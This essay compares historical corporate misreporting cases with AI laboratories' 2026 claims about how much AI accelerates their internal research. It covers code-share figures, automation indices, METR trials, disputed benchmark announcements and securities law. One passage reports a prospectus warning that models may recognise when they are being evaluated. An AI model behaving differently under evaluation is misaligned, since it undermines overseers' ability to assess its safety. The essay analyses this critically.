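A rule against picking favourable results would not have caught IBM or Theranos, because it only works when a firm has results to choose from. IBM never ran a rigorous trial of Watson, and Theranos published no comparison of its tests with ordinary ones.

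Hidden human effort matters only when a firm claims automation, and it ranges from typed hints at Google to almost the whole job at Nate, if the SEC is right. Secrecy is the least reliable guide of the five, because Google published its prompts on the day it released its video, hospitals published many studies of Watson, and many firms with working products keep secrets.

Nikola and Ovation are not in the table. An investor who looked only for these five patterns would not have discovered that Nikola's truck could not drive or that Ovation's program did not exist. The patterns can help detect subtle misreporting, but someone still has to check whether the product works.

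### Does share-based pay cause misreporting?

Musk and Saniger both stood to gain from a high valuation, but so do honest managers who own shares. Economists have tested whether share-based pay leads to misreporting, mostly by studying company accounts, and they disagree.

*Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) compared 95 companies that restated their accounts with companies of similar size in the same industries. Misstatements were far more likely when the chief executive held a large amount of "in-the-money" stock options, which let the holder buy shares for less than the market price. Bad news can greatly reduce what such options are worth. If a share trades at $50, an option to buy it at $40 yields $10, and a 10% fall in the share price halves that. Misstatements were also more likely at companies raising new money.

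By 2010 at least ten studies had looked for a link between executives' shareholdings and accounting irregularities. Eight found one, though they disagreed about which kind of shareholding was responsible. Researchers usually matched companies that had irregularities with similar companies that did not, then compared executives' pay. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, objected that matching on size and industry leaves many other differences between the companies.

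They instead matched chief executives who had similar companies, boards and lengths of service but stood to gain different amounts from a rise in the share price. This gave them 4,559 pairs from 2001 to 2005. They ranked the executives by how much each would gain from a 1% rise. The median gain was about $24,000 in the lowest fifth and $1.8 million in the highest.

Before the matching, companies in the highest fifth had 132 lawsuits over alleged accounting manipulation, against 45 in the lowest. Large companies give their chief executives much bigger shareholdings and probably attract more lawsuits, which would explain much of the gap. Within the matched pairs, however, the company whose executive had more to gain had slightly fewer lawsuits on average. Restatements and SEC enforcement actions showed no sign of the expected link either.

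The strength of this evidence depends on traits the researchers could not measure, such as an executive's appetite for risk. In pairs from the top two fifths, companies with weaker incentives had 55 restatements the following year, and those with stronger incentives had 31. If an unmeasured trait made the companies with restatements 1.37 times as likely to have weaker incentives, that difference would be only marginally significant. The difference in SEC actions, 29 against nine, would hold up unless that factor exceeded about six. However, when Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to an older sample of SEC cases, they found that the executives with the strongest incentives misreported more.

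The disagreement may arise partly because incentives matter only where checks are weak. In *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting*, Jayaraman and Milbourn found a link between shareholdings and misreporting only among companies whose auditors had little expertise in the industry. If this explanation is right, research claims should be more vulnerable to misreporting than company accounts, because usually nobody audits research claims.

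The best causal evidence concerns the timing of news. Executives often sell shares soon after they vest, which is when the executive becomes free to sell them. Boards set vesting dates about three years ahead on average, so the dates are unlikely to depend on what the company discovers that month. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) used these dates to predict sales. In months with a predicted sale, chief executives released 20% more of the news whose timing they controlled, such as product announcements, and they released less in the months on either side. Only positive news increased. One such release raised the share price by about 0.4% over 16 days, worth roughly $21,000 to the average executive. The practice is legal, the effect is small, and the news may all have been true.

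Misreporting can also lead companies to grant more stock options. Fortune (2017) described a study of 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting. During the alleged misreporting, they granted 14% more stock options than companies not accused of it, and they cut their grants by 32% once it stopped. Those without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those exposed by one. The researchers suspected that companies were using options to keep employees quiet.

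Incentives clearly affect when executives release good news. Whether incentives also lead them to make false statements seems to depend on the person and on who is checking. All drug companies gain from favourable trials, yet some makers of newer antidepressants reported every trial openly while another published only its successes.

### Optimistic investors

A firm's potential gain from lying changes with investors' mood. In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) studied US companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. They estimated the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of getting caught, because researchers see only detected frauds. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when optimism was extreme. This pattern arose from how closely investors monitored companies and how much executives'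 pay depended on short-term results.

A false report is worth most to a company when investors are moderately optimistic, because they will fund good results and ask few questions. Pessimistic investors check even good results before they pay, and wildly optimistic ones will fund the company whatever it reports. In Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013), Winton gave the example of internet companies that went public in the late 1990s without any revenue. They had no reason to falsify their accounts. But telecoms investors still wanted to see financial reports, and regulators later found fraud at several telecoms firms. Theranos's investors were moderately optimistic, but some wanted revenue figures and drug companies' opinions, and Holmes misrepresented both.

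The theory behind this work, in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007), also explains why fraud peaks late in a boom and comes to light in the bust that follows.

*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a working paper, found a similar pattern among start-ups. It covers 614 cases of alleged fraud at US companies backed by venture capital, including some that courts had dismissed. Companies that raised their first round in a hot market were more likely to face fraud allegations later. This need not contradict the finding that extreme optimism reduces fraud, because a start-up that raises money easily in a boom may have to justify its valuation to warier investors two or three years later. Start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control. Founders involved in these cases went on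 to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who were not, so the penalty for getting caught may be small.

### What exposed cases cannot show

The 13 cases cannot show how often firms misreport, because most came to light only when someone exposed them. They can also make a habit look like a warning sign when it is just as common among honest firms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms misreport, and 90% of firms are secretive, whether or not they misreport. Someone who studied only the exposed firms would find that about nine in ten were secretive. Yet only 90 of the 900 secretive firms misreport, the same 10% as among all 1,000.

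Some kinds of misreporting are also more likely to be exposed than others. If the miniLab had worked by 2015, few people would have looked into what Theranos showed Walgreens in 2013. The cases here therefore probably leave out firms that overstated their progress and then caught up, as well as firms that hid a success, since investors who have lost nothing rarely sue.

Dyck, Fang and colleagues reduced the problem by looking at companies that had just gone public, when they all face intense scrutiny. Venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely to face a shareholder class action within two years than comparable companies without venture capital, a gap equal to about half the average rate. Among all venture-backed companies that had raised at least $10 million, only 1.85% had been involved in a detected fraud, though the true share could be higher because some frauds go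 undetected.

It is better to start from a complete list, as the studies of antidepressant trials, FDA rejection letters and software announcements did. They counted the firms that reported openly or shipped on time as well as those that did not, so they can give a rate. The stories of Theranos and Nikola can only show how misreporting works.

### Records made before the result

The remedies with the best record made firms commit to a plan before they knew the results. The recast antidepressant trials came to light because drug companies had filed protocols with the FDA, and public registration let anyone check a trial against its original plan. Companies later published far more of their registered antidepressant trials than of their unregistered ones, though registration may not have been the cause.

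Accelerated approval works on the same principle, provided the FDA insists on a confirmatory trial that measures benefit to patients and not another surrogate.

A record made in advance does little good if outsiders can't read it. Study 329 had a protocol, but doctors could not compare it with the published article. Such a record also fails if the firm can decide afterwards what counts. Self-driving companies in California could do this with disengagements.

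Musk's predictions are public and dated, but his goal for 2019, "feature complete", had no agreed meaning. A register like the one for drug trials would have required Tesla to state in advance what the car had to do, on which roads, and how often a driver could intervene before the attempt counted as a failure.

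## What AI laboratories claim about AI speeding up their research

AI laboratories publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, but each writes its own definitions and takes its own measurements. Outsiders mainly want to know about AI research acceleration, the increase in research speed from using AI. The laboratories report proxies for this acceleration because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

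| Claim | What it counts | Who measured it | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026: AI generates 75% of new code | Code that AI generates and engineers approve | Google | Other Google figures count code differently |
| Anthropic, May 2026: Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Lines added to production code | Anthropic | Measures quantity, not value |
| Anthropic, September 2026: Claude writes over 90% of code contributions | "Contributions", which Anthropic does not define | Anthropic | No independent check |
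| Anthropic, August 2026: Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | Work that Claude mostly completes from a high-level prompt | Anthropic's own models | Measures who does the work, not how fast it goes |
| OpenAI, September 2026: it has an "automated research intern" | Well-defined tasks, some of which would take a researcher a few days | OpenAI | The definition sets no success rate |

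### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2026 he put the share at 75%. Google's engineers had reported a share of 50% in June 2024, counting only characters that people typed or accepted from AI suggestions and leaving out pasted text. That figure and Pichai's first could both be right, even though together they seem to show AI's share nearly halving in four months.

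Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had earlier put the share at 90% or more, but that figure included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers 80% a conservative estimate because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and people did not write all of the remaining code by hand.

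Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to list its shares, states that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that a contribution could be a line, an edit or a whole set of edits, and that the prospectus does not disclose how much of the code went into use without human changes. The prospectus also states that no third party had verified several of the company's operating metrics.

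Anthropic's figures for output per engineer grew even faster. In June it reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The prospectus put the average for July to September at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures don't necessarily mean that output rose more than fivefold in one quarter, because the first is for a typical engineer and the second is an average. A few engineers who run many agents can raise the average without changing what a typical engineer produces. If nine engineers out of ten produce eight times as much as before and the tenth produces 378 times as much, average output is 45 times the earlier level.

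The 45-fold increase is also hard to reconcile with the 90% share. If people wrote the remaining 10% by hand, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as the average engineer produced in 2024. Yet the prospectus describes engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work. Claude's true share may be closer to 98%, other automated tools may write much of the remaining 10%, or the two figures may count different things.

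Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* noted that these figures are part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. They also serve as advertising for Claude Code, the programming agent it sells. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, an amended prospectus went further, claiming that using Claude internally was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". It reported that the value of this use at customer prices had grown more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. That figure measures how much Claude the company uses, not how much it benefits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was to have each Claude help build the next.

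### From code share to research speed

Suppose coding takes 30% of research time and AI removes 80% of it. Coding then takes 6% of the original time, and everything else still takes 70%. A project that took 100 days now takes 76, so research runs 1.32 times as fast. More generally, if coding takes a share *f* of research time and AI removes a fraction *r* of it:

speed = 1 / (1 − *f* × *r*)

| Share of research time spent coding | Share of coding time AI removes | Research speed |
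|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 1.32 times |
| 30% | 100% | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 80% | 1.92 times |

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic acknowledges that the law applies to its own work. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck.

AI's share of the code is also a poor measure of *r*, the coding time saved. An engineer who accepts 80% of her code from Claude still has to explain what she wants, read the result and fix the mistakes. If this takes half the time she saved by not writing that code, AI has cut her coding time by only 40%, and research in the first example runs 1.14 times as fast. In June 2025, when AI was generating more than 30% of Google's new code, Pichai estimated that it had increased the company's engineering speed by 10%.

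An October 2026 report on Anthropic's workforce gives some idea of how much supervision agents need. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The report also found that engineers were submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, but cautioned that more code is not necessarily better code.

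The calculation can also understate AI's effect, because AI now does more than write code. If AI also cut the other 70% of research time by 40%, the project would take 48 days, and research would run about twice as fast. Researchers may also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic benefited from the fixes but did not save four years of work, because, according to the company, nobody would otherwise have made them.

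### The research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026, covers research as well as code. It uses a scale from the non-profit Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

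According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The company plans to update these figures regularly, though EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still quoted the August figure in mid-October.

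Converting the index into a speed requires knowing how much time Claude saves at each level. Suppose the percentages are shares of researchers' time, with Claude leading 26% and collaborating on another 64%. If Claude cuts the time spent on work it leads by 90% and on work it collaborates on by half, research runs 2.2 times as fast. If the cuts are only 30% and 10%, research runs less than 1.2 times as fast.

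Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. If the ratings were too generous, the 26% is too high, but the rise since February could still be real if they were equally generous for both months. Staff may also have changed how they record their work as they handed more of it to Claude. Outsiders could resolve much of this uncertainty by rating a sample of the same records.

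In another experiment, Anthropic used a Claude judge and checked whether it simply favoured Claude. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked various Claude models what to do next. The judge, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model available in November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model available in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge did not simply favour Claude, though it might still make other mistakes.

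### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a much more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

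This definition does not specify how often the system must succeed, on which tasks or with how much help, so sceptics can reasonably doubt a company's honest claim to have met the goal. OpenAI did publish some evidence for judging its claim. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than "a few days". An intern under human direction may need help, but providing it takes up researchers' time.

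OpenAI used AI to classify the tasks as successes or failures, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If most of the excluded tasks were failures, the true success rate was lower than the published one.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Eight hours that an agent spends on a bad idea count as a full workday in this ratio. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautioned that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

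The better signs of acceleration at OpenAI are that researchers ran more experiments each and asked colleagues for technical help less often. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown too. Posts in one of its main technical support channels fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what AI agents produced.

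OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as these measures. It still believed that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but did not say by what factor. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

### Evidence on actual speed

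Anthropic has come closest to saying how many times faster AI makes its research. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

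In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

METR's earlier finding that AI slowed developers down by 19% is a poor guide to current tools. In early 2026, METR reported that with newer tools, returning developers took about 18% less time and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

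The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether they made the same error, since they are different people using much better tools.

METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a different staff survey. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. The survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, but still criticised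 the survey.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. An AI laboratory might turn extra code into results more efficiently than other software developers, but it would need evidence other than the amount of code it writes to show this.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A test using an OpenAI model on one of the papers' questions had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete the coding without producing research an expert would accept.

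Anthropic's own experiment in April 2026 had a better result. Its agents investigated whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But Anthropic's staff had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Agents probably do better when they can check their progress against a score than when they have to decide what counts as a good answer.

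If AI is speeding up research, AI models should eventually improve faster. *When AI builds itself* cites METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The time horizon therefore grew 22-fold in the first year, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code until the end, and eightfold in the second. These figures do not show faster improvement after Claude took over the coding, but three models from one company cannot establish a trend, and progress might have slowed much more without Claude's help.

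Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This could be true even if Claude wrote nearly all the code and each researcher produced several times as much, because experiments still need computing power and people still choose which ones to run. The finding is the most useful of Anthropic's figures for an outsider because it concerns the pace of progress rather than the amount of work handed to AI.

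### Four disputed announcements

Outsiders can check some of AI laboratories' other claims, which gives some idea of how well such claims hold up. Some announcements are wrong, while others present accurate results misleadingly. Calling an announcement deceptive requires evidence that the people who made it knew their audience would believe something false.

The clearest error came from OpenAI staff in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site marked a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made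 a similar claim, apologised and said he had not meant to mislead anyone, but argued that searching the mathematical literature was still a useful ability. The claim was easy to check and both men backed down quickly, which suggests carelessness more than deception.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that humans can solve without instructions. That description fits only the higher of two scores that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published on the day OpenAI began releasing the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation treats the first score as the fair comparison with other companies' models. The second can still be a valid measure of what Astra does with OpenAI's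 tools, but comparing it with another model's standard score would credit Astra with an advantage that came partly from the software around it.

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery is about credit. On 23 September 2026 the company announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported. Anthropic's claim that Claude "helped" is compatible with the group's account, but readers would judge Claude's ability very differently depending on whether it worked out the main idea or received it from the researchers. The full record of what the group told Claude, and when, would show how much Claude added.

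Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the hardest to excuse. Meta advertised that a version of Llama 4 had placed second on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between answers from two unnamed models. That version was "optimized for conversationality" and was not the one developers could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena tightened its own rules.

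Meta replied that it experimented with many custom versions, and it denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions. Meta had disclosed in its announcement that the LMArena score came from an experimental chat version, so it did not completely hide the substitution. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. LeCun, who had left to start his own AI company, did not say that Meta had falsified any score. His account suggests that the team chose the flattering comparison deliberately, but no court or regulator is known to have found that Meta deceived anyone.

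## Where the comparison with AI laboratories holds and where it fails

LMArena could test the released version of Llama 4, so it could show that Meta had advertised a different one. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research. The older cases are therefore a better guide to AI laboratories' claims about their internal research than to claims about their products.

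### Large valuations and private evidence

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, wrote that a graph from an OpenAI employee had given him "major Theranos vibes". OpenAI was then worth about $150 billion and had not yet released GPT-5. The graph placed OpenAI's models on a curve that kept rising into the future. Its horizontal axis had dates, but its vertical axis had no label. It showed the step from GPT-4 to o1, then the newest model, as three times as big as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Marcus knew of no measurement that would give this result.

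In her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), Jessica Taylor described an organisation that expected human-level AI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would help others build it sooner. Such a forecast can attract money and staff, and outsiders can't refute reasons they haven't seen. This would be a problem even if everyone at the organisation were sincere.

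Much more money now depends on such claims. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a price that valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, so investors were paying about 30 times its annualized revenue, mostly for expected growth. thezvi reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless each Claude model helps build the next. If so, the value of the shares depends on how much each model helps, which only Anthropic can measure.

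Anthropic also needs the growth. Mint reports that the company has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. It owes $252 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of how much computing it uses. Its seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. Stakes this large give even honest founders a strong reason to prefer the flattering measure when several are available.

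### Products that customers can test

Theranos earned a little more than $100,000 in 2014, while Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending roughly $900 by September, even counting those who had left. Businesses would hardly increase their spending ninefold on a tool that did nothing, though they can be wrong about how much it helps them. But Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers.

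Marcus made the same concession about OpenAI. He had generally avoided comparing it with Theranos because customers could try OpenAI's products and judge for themselves. He preferred the comparison with WeWork, an office-rental company with a real business that investors had greatly overvalued. An overvalued OpenAI would be a bad investment, but it would not necessarily have misreported anything. He also complained that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 or its video generator Sora, and it released both within a year.

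An AI laboratory that exaggerates what its models can do loses customers to its competitors. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which was slow by its standards. thezvi attributes the slow growth partly to users' dislike of several Claude models at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Customers can try the same task on both companies' models in an afternoon. Theranos's patients could have compared its results with another laboratory's, but few had any reason to pay for the same test twice.

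Outside experts have also tended to expect too little from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and successful forecasters, concluded in 2026, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert was probably substantially underestimating progress. Tesla's cars, by contrast, kept falling short of forecasts. The institute's finding also weakens Taylor's argument, since outsiders can now watch released models improve without relying on anyone's secret reasons. But the finding concerns benchmarks, and is little evidence of how much faster a laboratory's researchers work.

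| | Ability of released models | Speed of internal research |
|---|---|---|
| Who can measure it | Anyone with access | The laboratory and any evaluators it admits |
| Natural comparison | A rival's model on the same task | The same researchers without AI |
| Time to expose an overstatement | Often days or weeks | Possibly years |
| Easiest thing to hide | Unfavourable test scores | Most of the evidence |

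Even tests of released models have limits. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Models also develop unexpected abilities during training, and Anthropic may not notice some of them until after release. A laboratory could therefore unknowingly understate what its model can do.

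Outsiders can look in a laboratory's products and accounts for the effects of faster research. According to Infobae, Anthropic credits its use of Claude with advances that let it train and run models with fewer computing resources. Its computing costs did fall as a share of revenue, from 201% in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. But revenue rose fourteenfold over the same period, which alone could explain the fall.

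### Reasons to understate

Unlike Theranos, AI laboratories sometimes have a reason to understate their progress, because evidence of very fast research can trigger costly safety duties. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines its highest level of concern about self-improving AI partly by speed. A model would reach that level if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

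Public alarm is another reason. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A laboratory that announced a fivefold acceleration could expect prompt calls for regulation.

Suppose a laboratory's evidence suggests that AI makes its research 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast, and a safety duty applies once research is twice as fast as before. The laboratory could emphasise the low end to regulators and the high end to investors without saying anything false to either. Tesla similarly described its software more soberly to California's regulators than to investors.

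Anthropic's statements differ in emphasis. In a September safety document, it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In its amended prospectus in October, it described its internal use of Claude as "continuously accelerating" development. Both can be true if AI has made research faster but less than twice as fast. An investor who read only the prospectus would have missed the September finding.

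Fear of regulation has not kept the laboratories quiet. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later it published its account of how much code Claude writes and urged an industry-wide pause, as Fortune (2026) reported. Investors can take a warning that AI may soon improve itself as a sign that the company's technology is powerful, so the same statement can frighten the public and support the share price.

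The warnings in Anthropic's draft prospectus are hard to interpret for a similar reason. About 80 of the 261 pages in its main body cover risks, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of the rocket company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that AI-led research could pass flaws from one model to the next, and that new models might arrive faster than Anthropic can evaluate them. thezvi nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played down the danger. The page count is weak evidence either way, because companies also list risks to protect themselves in court.

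### The missing cases of hidden success

None of the 13 cases involves a firm that hid a success. IBM, Theranos and the drug companies all hid weaknesses.

Organizations do sometimes hide success. Before its share listing in 2004, Google concealed how profitable its search advertising was, so that Microsoft and Yahoo would not compete harder for the market. The prospectus that the law required it to publish showed nearly $1 billion in revenue for the previous year. In the early 1970s, researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ invented the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which protects online payments. GCHQ kept the work secret until it chose to disclose it in 1997, long after academics had found the same methods independently.

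None of the 13 cases involves a hidden success, but few people complain about hidden successes, so this is only weak evidence that AI laboratories don't hide theirs. The cases also can't be used to estimate how much a laboratory might be leaving out. If a laboratory reports that AI has doubled its research speed, the history of overstatement makes a true speedup of 1.3 times plausible, and the reasons to understate make a speedup of three times possible.

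A laboratory would struggle to hide a large acceleration indefinitely, because it has to release better models to earn money from them. But it can use a new model internally for months first, and those months matter most to a regulator trying to act in time.

### What the law covers

Laboratories that raise money privately are still subject to fraud law. Nisli (2026), in *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?*, notes that the main US antifraud provisions apply equally to private and listed companies. They covered OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026, as they had covered Theranos's fundraising.

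Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. The table of SEC cases also draws on Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) and Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026).

| Date | Defendant | What the SEC disputed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers | How they used AI to support investing | Settled for a combined $400,000 |
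| April 2025 | Albert Saniger of Nate | AI completed purchases | Denies parallel criminal charges; no ruling |
| April 2025 | Ramil Palafox of PGI Global | An AI trading platform existed | 20 years in prison |
| August 2026 | GenesisAI and its former chief executive | A marketplace for AI models had a waiting list of customers | Settled, with a $50,000 penalty for the former chief executive |
| September 2026 | Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro | AI produced trading signals or ran trading bots | Pending |

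Most of these cases concern a product that allegedly did not exist or did almost nothing the company claimed. They offer little guidance on a laboratory whose AI speeds up research by half but whose executives claim a fourfold speedup. Private lawsuits come closer to testing this kind of exaggeration. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) describes a 2025 suit alleging that the medical company Tempus overstated its AI capabilities and the value of its contracts. Investor class actions over AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

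Anthropic took on stricter duties when it listed its shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares issued under a registration statement can sue the company over a material false statement in it without proving that the company made the statement knowingly or recklessly. Anthropic could therefore be liable if its figure for Claude's share of code contributions were materially wrong, even through an honest mistake. Its warning that nobody outside the company had verified some of its metrics would not excuse a false one.

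Anthropic is harder to hold liable for statements of belief in its prospectus, and it introduced its statement about accelerating development with "we believe". But under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a company can be liable for a sincere opinion if it misled investors by leaving out facts about the basis for that opinion. Investors would need to show what Anthropic knew about its research speed and did not disclose. It would be easier for them to show that the subject mattered to them, because Anthropic made it central to its business plan.

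The safe harbour does not protect forecasts in the prospectus, though courts can still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings. The safe harbour can cover Anthropic's later forecasts, such as those on earnings calls. But the listing also gives short sellers a reason to investigate the company.

OpenAI has not reached this stage. It announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, but Altman later ruled out a listing that year. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reported that he cited the work needed on safety. OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027.

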